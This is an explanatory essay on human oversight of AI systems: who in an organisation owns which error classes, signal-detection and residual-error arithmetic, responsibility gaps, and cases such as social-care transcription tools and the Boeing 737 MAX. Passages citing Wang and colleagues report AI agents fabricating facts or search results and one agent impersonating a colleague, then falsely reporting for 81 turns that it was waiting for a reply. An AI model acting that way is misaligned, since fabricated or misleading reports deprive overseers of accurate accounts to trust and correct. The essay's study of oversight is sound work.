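# What human overseers of AI systems are responsible for catching

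## What human oversight of AI is, and why its scope matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations assign this work to overseers, sometimes as a whole job and often in addition to an existing one. Hospitals use human oversight for software that reads scans, car companies for self-driving vehicles they are testing, and social media companies for software that looks for harmful posts. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

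Many councils in Britain now give social workers AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft the official case record from it. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, published a study of these tools based on 39 interviews, most of them with social workers, across 17 local authorities. Councils, vendors and social workers agreed that social workers were responsible for checking and correcting the drafts. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar for people who work in children's care, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, reported "very little consensus" on what the check should involve. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the draft into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and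 took so long that the tool saved them no time.

Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one interviewee who found that the tool had recorded suicidal ideation although the client had "at no point" talked about it. Another had seen wrong names, or a passage about somebody's cat, in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Nobody told the researchers that they were missing errors in their own work, though people worried about what they saw in their colleagues' records. It is hard to know how often errors slip through, because councils mostly measure the time the tools save.

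A careful reader can catch an invented symptom, but careful reading does not reveal every error. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (LSE) describes research at the London School of Economics on AI-written summaries of case notes. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, while similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described as less serious. A social worker who checks one woman's record against the conversation sees, at most, a rather mild summary. The bias shows only when someone compares many records. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes that low-level, persistent gender bias might be harder for a social worker to spot than plain inaccuracy (Parker, 2026). She also writes that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, which,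 taken literally, includes responsibility for an error they have no means of seeing.

The public places great value on human checking. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the same webinar about an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, a social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and a social worker checked it. In the third, the tool wrote the summary and the text did not mention a check. Carers who read the third version rated the process much lower on nearly every measure, including transparency and whether the person had been treated as a person. Mentioning a check was enough to prevent this drop, even though the description would also have fit a two-minute skim.

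### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as a "deliberate human activity" whose purpose is to reduce the risks of using an AI system on a particular task to a sufficiently low level. The paper grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Someone who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. Several people often share the work. One person may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that front-line staff and developers are talking to each other. Gaube and colleagues add that somebody must allocate these tasks explicitly.

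Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or professional norms. Intervention means responding to a risk found through monitoring by correcting an output, halting a process, having the system retrained, or escalating the case to someone with more authority or expertise. Between the two, the overseer assesses the risk and decides whether to act, then monitors the result of any action. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist using an AI tool to detect bleeding in head CT scans notices that the tool has misread a scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. An overseer may also decide to do nothing, which will usually be correct if the tool is good.

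Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. By this measure, a person's presence does not count in itself. A two-minute skim may be adequate for catching wrong names but useless for catching a subtle change of emphasis.

Other definitions are narrower. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, requires at least one human operator who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It focuses on real-time oversight, because a person can still act before an output takes effect. That focus makes sense for the invented suicidal thoughts, but it leaves out the slant against women, which nobody can see in real time. The broader definition is therefore more useful for deciding who should catch which problems.

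### Three aims and three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe three aims of human oversight, in increasing order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and needs to understand the situation well enough to do so safely. The second is error detection, in which the overseer identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it, often while the system keeps operating as normal. Its success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether this particular overseer can detect it, and whether any available intervention would help. The third is synergy, in which the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

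The social workers seem to have pursued different aims without anyone having chosen between them, though all of them could truthfully say they had checked the draft. Some skimmed for glaring errors, which is a modest form of error detection. Others read line by line because they wanted a record that matched their own experience of the conversation. That aim is closer to synergy, and it took them hours.

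The framework also separates three layers of oversight, which differ in what the overseer can see and change. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight addresses the system or how people use it. For example, a designer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and eventually retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The layers describe roles, so one person can occupy several. A radiologist who overrides a reading and also reports a pattern of bad readings to the developers passes information from the real-time layer to the systemic one.

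An invented symptom should therefore be caught in the real-time layer, where the person who held the conversation can recognise it. The slant against women should be caught in the systemic layer, and Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions. Councils do not always assign staff to both layers. In Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, the director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the webinar that staff must edit every AI-written note and take ownership of it. First-line managers then make sure that the records are personal to the child or family and do not look machine-made. The managers' check has a clearer target than most, but a manager who reads records one at a time is hardly better placed than the social worker to notice a difference that appears only in the average.

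### Misses, false alarms and base rates

An error class is a set of failures grouped together so that an organisation can make one party responsible for catching them. In the social workers' case, invented statements are one class, wrong names another, and unequal descriptions of men and women a third. The owner of a class is the person, team or automated check responsible for catching it. An overseer's remit is the set of error classes that the overseer owns.

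An overseer who is responsible for catching a class of errors may still miss them. Psychologists study this kind of detection with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone separates a signal from background noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, so the signal is an error. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the standard terms. A hit is a signal the person detects, a miss is a signal the person takes for noise, and a false alarm is noise the person takes for a signal.

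Suppose a social worker checks 1,000 draft records, 100 of which contain an invented statement. The base rate, the share of cases in which the error occurs, is 10 per cent. She corrects 80 of the 100 and misses 20, so her catch rate, the share of errors reaching her that she detects and corrects, is 80 per cent. She also deletes something the client really said from 90 of the 900 sound records, so her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. A little under half of her corrections, 80 out of 170, are right.

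Now suppose the vendor improves the tool until only 10 records in 1,000 contain an invention, while her skill at spotting them stays the same. She catches 8 and misses 2. At the same false-alarm rate, she also spoils 99 of the 990 sound records. Only 8 of her 107 corrections are now right, about one in thirteen, and the other 99 remove something true. Her checking looks much worse only because the software improved.

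A high catch rate can mislead in another way, because an overseer can raise it simply by objecting more often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses two standard formulas to tell skill from suspicion. With H for the hit rate (here the same thing as the catch rate), FA for the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, they are:

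$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell errors from sound work. The criterion, c, falls as a person becomes readier to call something an error. The social worker in the example has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.2. A colleague who catches 95 per cent of the inventions but also spoils 32 per cent of the sound records would have the same d′ and a c of about −0.6. A manager who counted only the errors caught would promote the colleague, who is readier to call something an error but no better at telling errors from sound work. The paper therefore recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors in a test, and scoring false alarms too.

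d′ is hard to estimate when errors are rare. An overseer who encounters two errors and catches both has an observed catch rate of 100 per cent, for which the formula gives an infinite d′. The paper adopts a common correction that adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83 per cent. This keeps d′ finite, but two cases are still weak evidence of how well an overseer detects errors.

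### Who is supposed to notice?

An organisation that relies on human overseers should be able to say, for each way the system can fail, who is supposed to notice and whether they can. The law does not provide these answers. The AI Act's provision on human oversight, European Commission's *Article 14*, refers to detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" but does not list any. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, observes in the Dagstuhl seminar's report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, that the Act contains few specifications on technical design. The developer has to determine suitable oversight measures, and the organisation that uses the system has to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

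Open wording is defensible in a law that must cover very different machines, but it works only if someone at a lower level fills in the detail. The EDPS finds that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols for when a person should intervene, so operators may not know whether they are allowed to challenge an output. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it but no clear guidelines on when or how to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

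Private users of chatbots get even less guidance. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), providers disclose that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check the responses. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the AI Act does not require people to conduct oversight in a private setting, so nobody has formally assigned them this task.

A broad instruction does have an advantage. A council that had listed likely errors might well have left out a false report of suicidal thoughts, which a social worker with a general duty to check the draft caught. But she could not tell from that duty whether two minutes is enough, or which errors someone else is looking for. Research has not settled these questions either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes most existing work as either conceptual or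 limited to controlled experiments on largely artificial checking tasks. It is therefore worth looking closely at how people with real oversight responsibilities work. Those responsibilities take four main forms.

A safety driver in a test vehicle is responsible for catching every failure, listed or not. A remote assistant for driverless cars is responsible only when the car's software requests help. A content moderator handles severe or disputed cases and leaves most decisions to software. A person who supervises AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance) may be responsible only for the actions that an automated monitor flags or that turn up in a sample.

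## Error classes and the ways they go unowned

Each of those four remits depends on a way of sorting failures into classes, and classes that help engineers repair a system may be little help to the person watching it.

Suppose a housing association uses AI software to read tenants' repair requests, rank them by urgency and book contractors. The software sometimes ranks a smell of gas as routine. It sends plumbers to the wrong flat, tells tenants a repair is finished when nobody has come, and occasionally gives one tenant's phone number to another. On average, it books later appointments for tenants who write poor English. The association could sort these five failures in at least six ways.

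### Six ways to divide failures

A lawyer would probably start by sorting the errors by kind of harm. The gas smell is then a safety problem, the phone number a privacy problem and the later appointments a form of discrimination. Langer and colleagues similarly separate inaccurate outputs from unfair ones. Sorting this way makes it easy to match a failure to the right expertise, but it doesn't show how anyone would come across the failure. The association's data protection officer, for example, knows what a privacy breach is but may never read a message to a tenant.

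Dividing by severity lets the association put its best people on gas leaks. But the software has to judge severity before anyone has looked at the case properly, so a gas leak that it ranks as routine goes into the routine queue, which nobody checks. Dividing by severity also hides volume, since a thousand wasted plumber visits can add up to serious harm even though each is trivial.

Engineers usually want to know an error's cause because it determines the repair. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), an international safety standard, covers hazards that arise when a driving system has no broken parts but its design or performance falls short. It leaves component faults to another series of standards and excludes cyberattacks. This division gives specialists clear jobs but is much less useful to a person sitting in the car, because a car that brakes for no visible reason looks the same from the driver's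 seat whether a sensor has broken, the software has mistaken a shadow for a wall, or somebody has hacked it.

The same symptom can have several different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the point where each went wrong. In 44 of the runs, a check had approved something it should have rejected. The model traced those 44 failures to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs between agents, four misread observations and two defective briefs. Catching a fabrication would have required looking for the source of a claimed fact, while catching a corrupted handoff would have required checking whether the task was the one the user had set. No person has rechecked the model's labels, and Wang and colleagues would not be surprised if a human check changed some of them.

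A single accident can also have several kinds of cause. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, divide failures of human oversight into those of the AI components, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances such as bad laws. They find failures in all five categories in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The scheme is useful to an investigator, but it does not specify who should have been watching for each failure.

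The easiest way to choose which requests a person reviews is by the AI system's own confidence, because software can apply this test without anyone reading the case. Requests that score below some threshold go to a person, and the rest go through, so nobody reviews the errors the system makes confidently. In 25 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trouble began when an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it had not performed, and treated it as real. Those agents did not produce confidence scores, so the evidence is indirect, but a rule that looked for signs of doubt would have found few. Signs of doubt also have to reach someone who can respond. In 14 runs, an agent only voiced uncertainty, for instance by asking for verification, and nobody acted on it.

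Failures also differ in how much time they leave for a response. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory oversight, which roughly means oversight during, after and before the system's work. This division shows where a person cannot be the last line of defence. For example, nobody can retract a phone number once the software has sent it out. But an overseer's time to respond starts only when they learn of the problem. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the Uber car's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before it, which left a driver who relied on the warning no time to respond.

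The last way to classify errors is by whether they show in a single output or only across many. The wrong phone number is visible in one message, but the later appointments are visible only when someone compares groups of tenants. This classification shows which layer of oversight could catch an error, but it works less well for errors in how the steps of one job fit together. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only one of those reports would have seen nothing odd.

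Organisations can combine these bases, and the housing association would need to. When choosing an owner, though, they should first consider the time available and where the error shows, because these determine who could catch it at all. Severity then helps them decide how much effort to put into catching it. The cause can be left until someone has to repair the software.

### How many errors are left

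A simple model helps to show what a division of errors achieves. Suppose a class produces *n* errors, a share *r* of them reaches a person, and the person catches a share *d* of those. The person sees *nr* errors and corrects *nrd*, so the number left is:

$$n - nrd = n(1 - rd)$$

Here *d* is the catch rate and has no connection with the *d′* of signal detection theory.

Suppose the software ranks 200 urgent requests as routine in a year. It has low confidence in 60 of them (30 per cent) and refers those to a dispatcher. She catches 54 (90 per cent), so 146 errors remain. If the association trained her to catch all 60, 140 would still remain because she never sees them. Referring twice as many of the errors to her would help far more, because at the same catch rate she would correct 108 and 92 would remain.

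However, the catch rate may not stay the same. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that when decisions arrive faster than a person can verify them, the person keeps approving them but relies on superficial signals, such as a row of passed tests. They give no measurements, so it is unclear how soon this happens. In the model, if doubling the dispatcher's share of the errors to 60 per cent also halved her catch rate to 45 per cent, she would still correct 54 errors and leave 146, despite doing much more work.

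With several checks, each one lets through a share 1 − *rd* of the errors. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, these shares multiply:

$$n(1 - r_1d_1)(1 - r_2d_2)\cdots(1 - r_kd_k)$$

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of a joint failure stays at 10 per cent and the other nine techniques add nothing to the first. The paper is about techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to people, whose checks are often not independent either.

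For the housing association, a second dispatcher with the same figures as the first would cut the 146 remaining errors to about 107 if she saw her own random 30 per cent of the misranked requests. If she read the same 60 requests as her colleague, about 141 would remain. Even if her judgement were entirely independent of her colleague's, it would hardly matter, because the same routing rule keeps the other 140 errors from both of them.

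The model leaves out false alarms, which create new errors, and gives a gas leak the same weight as a wasted plumber visit. It also requires a value for *n*, which nobody has for an error class that nobody has thought of.

### Six gaps

An error class is unowned if errors of that kind can occur and no one is responsible for catching them. In the model, this means the organisation has done nothing to raise *rd* above zero, so any errors that are caught are caught by luck. Sometimes no one is assigned to the class. In other cases someone is assigned but cannot do the job or thinks somebody else is doing it.

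The plainest gap is a class of error that nobody listed. When the housing association's staff listed errors in ranking and booking, they did not think that the software might close a request because a tenant replied "thanks" to an automatic message, before anyone had repaired anything. Wang and colleagues found a real case of an unlisted class. In 26 of 58 runs in one public collection of agent failures, a content filter had crashed the agent in charge of the team. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labelling scheme had no category for errors from outside the agents, so the people who labelled it had to blame an agent for each failure. In 21 of the 25, they blamed an agent other than the one that had crashed. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a plain text search, so this count does not depend on the AI model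 they used for labelling.

A class of errors can also be assigned to someone who never sees them. The association makes its gas safety manager responsible for catching dangerous faults that the software has underrated. But the software sends the manager only the requests it ranks as dangerous, and the underrated ones go to someone else's queue. The manager can therefore catch only harmless requests ranked too high, so *r* for the underrated faults is zero, however good the manager is at the job.

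Other owners see the error but cannot act on it. For example, a night dispatcher reads a request about a smell of gas and notices that the software has ranked it as routine, but she has no permission to change the ranking. She can only leave a note for the morning. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight of this kind, which makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, creates an illusion of control. The EDPS also says that adding a person often fails to prevent harmful outcomes because that person lacks control over the system.

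Romanchuk and Bondar's "responsibility vacuum" closely resembles these last two gaps. They define it as a decision that takes effect although no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Their main example is a programmer who approves code written by AI agents. The programmer has the authority that the night dispatcher lacks, but not enough time to read the code, and approves it because the automated tests have passed. Those tests show that the program builds and passes the existing checks, but not that the checks are sufficient or that the code does what anyone wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar do not count the result as human error, because everyone follows the procedure correctly.

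When two parties could both catch an error, each may leave it to the other. The software's vendor assumes that the housing association checks how well the system understands Polish, since the association knows its tenants. The association assumes that the vendor tested this before selling the product. Formally designating overseers does not always prevent the problem. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between its two designated overseers.

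European law leaves room for the same gap between companies. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that under the AI Act the provider of a high-risk system chooses the oversight measures, while the organisation that uses the system knows the circumstances of its use. As they read the Act, the two do not have to cooperate on oversight before the system goes into use, so both may miss biases that arise only in a particular setting. The provider must monitor the system after sale and can learn from its customers that way, but only once the system is in use. The gap can widen when more parties are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when several AI agents trigger one another's actions.

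A case can also be sorted into the wrong class. A tenant writes that she gets headaches whenever the boiler is on. Any gas engineer would suspect carbon monoxide, but the software files the message under heating and comfort, and the heating team promptly books a visit for the following week. Both classes have competent owners, but nobody is responsible for checking the sorting. Similarly, in ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question.

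The last gap is a pattern visible only in aggregate. The association's target is to carry out routine repairs within 14 days. Tenants who write fluent English wait six days on average, and the others wait nine. A dispatcher who checks bookings one by one correctly finds that each is within the target. As with the slant against women in the social workers' records, somebody has to be responsible for comparing the two groups. Here that person also needs records of which tenants write fluent English, and the association may never have thought to keep them.

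### Unowned, accepted or failed

An error that gets through does not prove that its class was unowned. The association may have decided to accept the risk, or the owner may have missed the error. The remedy depends on the cause. An unowned class needs an owner, a missed error may call for better training or fewer cases per person, and an accepted risk may call for reconsidering the decision.

Accepting an error class takes more than knowing about it and doing nothing. SNIA's *risk acceptance*, an entry in a data-storage trade association's dictionary, gives the international definition of the term as an informed decision to take a particular risk, and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. If the head of repairs works out that wrong-flat bookings cost about £40 each, decides that 20 a month are tolerable and checks the figure every quarter, that class is accepted.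 But suppose a team leader has known for a year about the longer waits for some tenants, has told nobody and has no power to decide the matter. That class is unowned, because nobody with the power to accept it has decided to.

It also matters who gets to accept a risk. The head of repairs loses nothing when a tenant waits in all day for a plumber who has gone to the wrong flat, and few tenants have a say in whether to accept that risk. In American military practice, representatives of a system's users take part in any decision to accept a high or serious safety risk, and can block it, because the users are the ones exposed. This practice is described in slides from NDIA (2015), a defence industry association.

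An owned class has failed when its owner had the means to catch the error and did not, but a miss doesn't always mean the owner did the job badly. A dispatcher who catches 90 per cent of misranked requests will miss six of the 60 that reach her in a year, and she may be doing the job as well as anyone could. Those six are residual errors of an owned class. The association also accepted them if it knew roughly how many to expect and decided that this was good enough. If it assumed that she would catch everything, it took a risk without deciding to.

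An unowned error class can look owned when someone catches an error by luck. For example, a plumber who comes to mend a tap might smell gas and call the emergency line. Nobody was responsible for catching that leak, and the next one may go unnoticed if no plumber happens to be there.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris is harder to classify. Chiodo and colleagues include it among their cases, although the alarm system contained no AI. The alarm detected the fire and an employee was on duty to respond, so this class of error nominally had an owner. But it was his third day in the job, he was working unsupervised, and the alarm message did not give the exact location. He had to send a guard to look, a six-minute climb, and the guard went up to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. The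 brigade was called more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

A reasonable test is whether a competent person with the same information, training and powers would probably have caught the error in time. If so, the owner failed; otherwise the error class was unowned, even if the rota named someone. By this test, whoever designed the procedure was at fault for the first part of the delay, since nobody could have confirmed the fire quickly with that message and that staircase. The call to the manager is more arguable. Chiodo and colleagues put it down partly to a lack of courage, but they also list insufficient power and support.

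A failure that nobody could have foreseen can still have an owner, because ownership is a separate question from blame. It is owned if somebody held a catch-all remit, which covers every failure, listed or not. For example, a safety driver is still responsible for braking when the test car does something no engineer had thought of. If no one was responsible for catching the failure, it is unowned, but it may be nobody's fault, since it is odd to say that an organisation neglected to assign something it could not have imagined.

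An organisation can also decide in advance how much unforeseen failure it will tolerate. ISO's standard has a separate clause on evaluating the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as showing that a car is sufficiently unlikely to meet further scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. A carmaker that does this accepts a total amount of risk without knowing which scenarios make it up. Someone can review that decision, but it doesn't identify which failures to look for.

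An organization can be excused for failing to foresee a class of error only the first time it occurs. The American military's safety standard, which AcqNotes quotes, requires someone to accept the revised risk when experience in service reveals a new hazard or shows that a known one is worse than people thought. The housing association could hardly have guessed that "thanks" would close a request. After the first tenant complains, it can assign an owner to this class of error or decide to tolerate it. If it does neither, it can't claim that the second closed request was unforeseen.

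## What it takes to be responsible for an error class

Suppose the housing association responds to the tenant's complaint about her "thanks" by making its tenant services manager responsible for requests that close too early. The manager's colleagues could interpret this in several ways.

### Four senses of responsibility

The manager may have only a task. Every morning she looks for requests that closed before anyone visited and reopens them. Every owner has at least a task, and an organisation can assign one in a job description before anything has gone wrong.

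The manager may also have to answer for the error. If a tenant waits a month for a repair, she owes the tenant and her director an explanation. People routinely answer for work they did not do, as the head of repairs does for the dispatchers. When the owner of an error class is an automated check, a person still has to answer for the errors, because software can have the task of reopening requests but cannot owe anyone an explanation.

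Someone can be responsible for an error without deserving blame for it. The manager deserves blame if she skipped the morning search to leave early, but not if the IT department never gave her access to closed requests. In that case she would still have to explain what happened, but her lack of access would excuse her.

Legal liability can fall on someone who did not have the task of catching the error and deserves no blame. Lawmakers sometimes shift it on purpose. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, shields the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that injured people can still rely on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026.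 The directive includes a presumption in the injured person's favour where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A software company could therefore be liable for an error that nobody had the task of catching.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Philosophers generally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could affect it, knew enough about it and were in control of their own actions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define an effective overseer by four conditions.

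The overseer needs causal power, meaning some action that would reduce the risk. For a factory robot, this might be a stop button. For software that scores university applications, it may be enough that an admissions officer can ignore a score and report the problem. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or an objection nobody will act on, does not count. If a tenant smells gas at midnight, the night dispatcher's note for the morning shift is hardly better than a pseudo-option.

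Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. An overseer can know enough and still be unsure about a good deal.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack it, and so may a healthy person in a badly designed job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

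Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use the override to disadvantage applicants of colour. More ordinary conflicts also weaken oversight. A human resources manager who has to hire the strongest candidates and also correct unfair rankings may find the two duties clash. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

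On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are enough to make someone morally responsible, and they are effective if they also have fitting intentions. The racist overseer lacks only fitting intentions, and so is fully responsible but does more harm than good. A conscientious person who cannot see the errors lacks epistemic access, and so is neither responsible nor effective.

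Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility in relation to "some aspect of the world", so it makes sense to apply the conditions to one error class at a time. A dispatcher may meet all four conditions for bookings for the wrong flat but lack epistemic access to the longer waits of tenants who write poor English. If several people meet the conditions for the same risk, they share responsibility for it.

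### Can someone own errors they cannot catch?

The association made its gas safety manager responsible for dangerous faults that the software underrates, then sent those faults to a different queue. There is a short argument that this class has no owner:

1. The owner of an error class is whoever is responsible for catching the errors in it.
2. Nobody is responsible for catching errors that they have no way of catching.
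3. Catching an error takes both noticing it and stopping or correcting it in time.
4. The gas safety manager cannot notice the underrated faults.

It follows that the manager does not own the class, whatever the job description says.

People use "responsible" in two senses, and a critic could object that the argument relies on both. The manager does have the task, and the director could discipline the manager for neglecting it. On this view, the manager lacks only moral responsibility, which is what Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe. Requiring an owner to be able to catch the errors is indeed a choice about how to use the word "owner", made because an organisation names owners so that somebody will catch the errors. If the association counts the manager as an owner, its list of owners will look complete while every underrated gas leak goes through.

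The claim that responsibility requires ability also faces counterexamples. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, the gas safety manager could have asked for a sample of the routine queue or told the director that the job was impossible. A manager who kept quiet may well deserve blame. But blame does not protect the tenants, and no one is responsible for catching the leaks until someone gives the manager access to them.

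The person who notices an error need not be the one who stops it. A dispatcher who can only leave notes may share responsibility for an error class with a colleague who can change rankings, provided the note arrives in time, as it would for a dripping tap but not for a gas leak.

Whether someone "cannot" catch an error is a question of fact, and usually one of degree. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a continuum and leave open how much is enough. A dispatcher who would catch 90 per cent of the errors in a class can be responsible for it and one who would catch none cannot, but there is no natural threshold between them. The organisation has to set a minimum catch rate and find out whether the person reaches it, although it is much easier to assume that they will.

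### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS contained no AI, but Boeing relied on people to catch its mistakes. The software acted on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, so one faulty sensor could activate it. That happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

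Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it should not. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. Partly for that reason, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

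The assumed pilot reaction time was four seconds. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* divides this into one second to recognise that something is wrong and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. According to a review by international regulators, quoted in Bellamy (2019), the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in the four seconds the pilot was assumed to need.

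On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted nine seconds. The captain first used the trim switches to counter it about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began.

Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in real flights also set off the stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing also decided, with approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to keep MCAS out of pilots' documentation, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

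The case is hard because the pilots had a way to stop MCAS. Two cutout switches disconnected the motor it was using. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. Boeing could also argue that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because the procedure they had memorised dealt with unwanted stabiliser movement whatever its cause.

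That defence has weaknesses. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS worked in bursts. It stopped when a pilot trimmed the nose up and could start again five seconds later. The crew that survived also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat, who recognised what was happening and told them what to do, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The next day's crew had no such help, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. That crew had causal power over the error but poor epistemic access to it. It seems unlikely that most competent crews would have done better with what they knew, and if so, pilots were only nominally responsible for this error class.

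The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, the FAA had told pilots what a false sensor reading might look like and instructed them to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. The crew discussed the switches after the second MCAS movement and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. This error class is harder to call unowned, but knowing which switches to use was not enough to save the aircraft.

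In the model of residual errors, Boeing had in effect set the pilots' catch rate at 100 per cent. According to investigators cited by ThePrint, the regulations did not require manufacturers to allow for human failure when calculating the probability of a system failure. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the international regulators' report, recommends removing or reducing hazards through design and relying on pilots as little as possible. A design that compared the two sensors, for example, could have caught the false reading before any pilot had to.

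### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may cause harm that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted or prevented. Blaming them would be unfair and blaming the machine would be pointless, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

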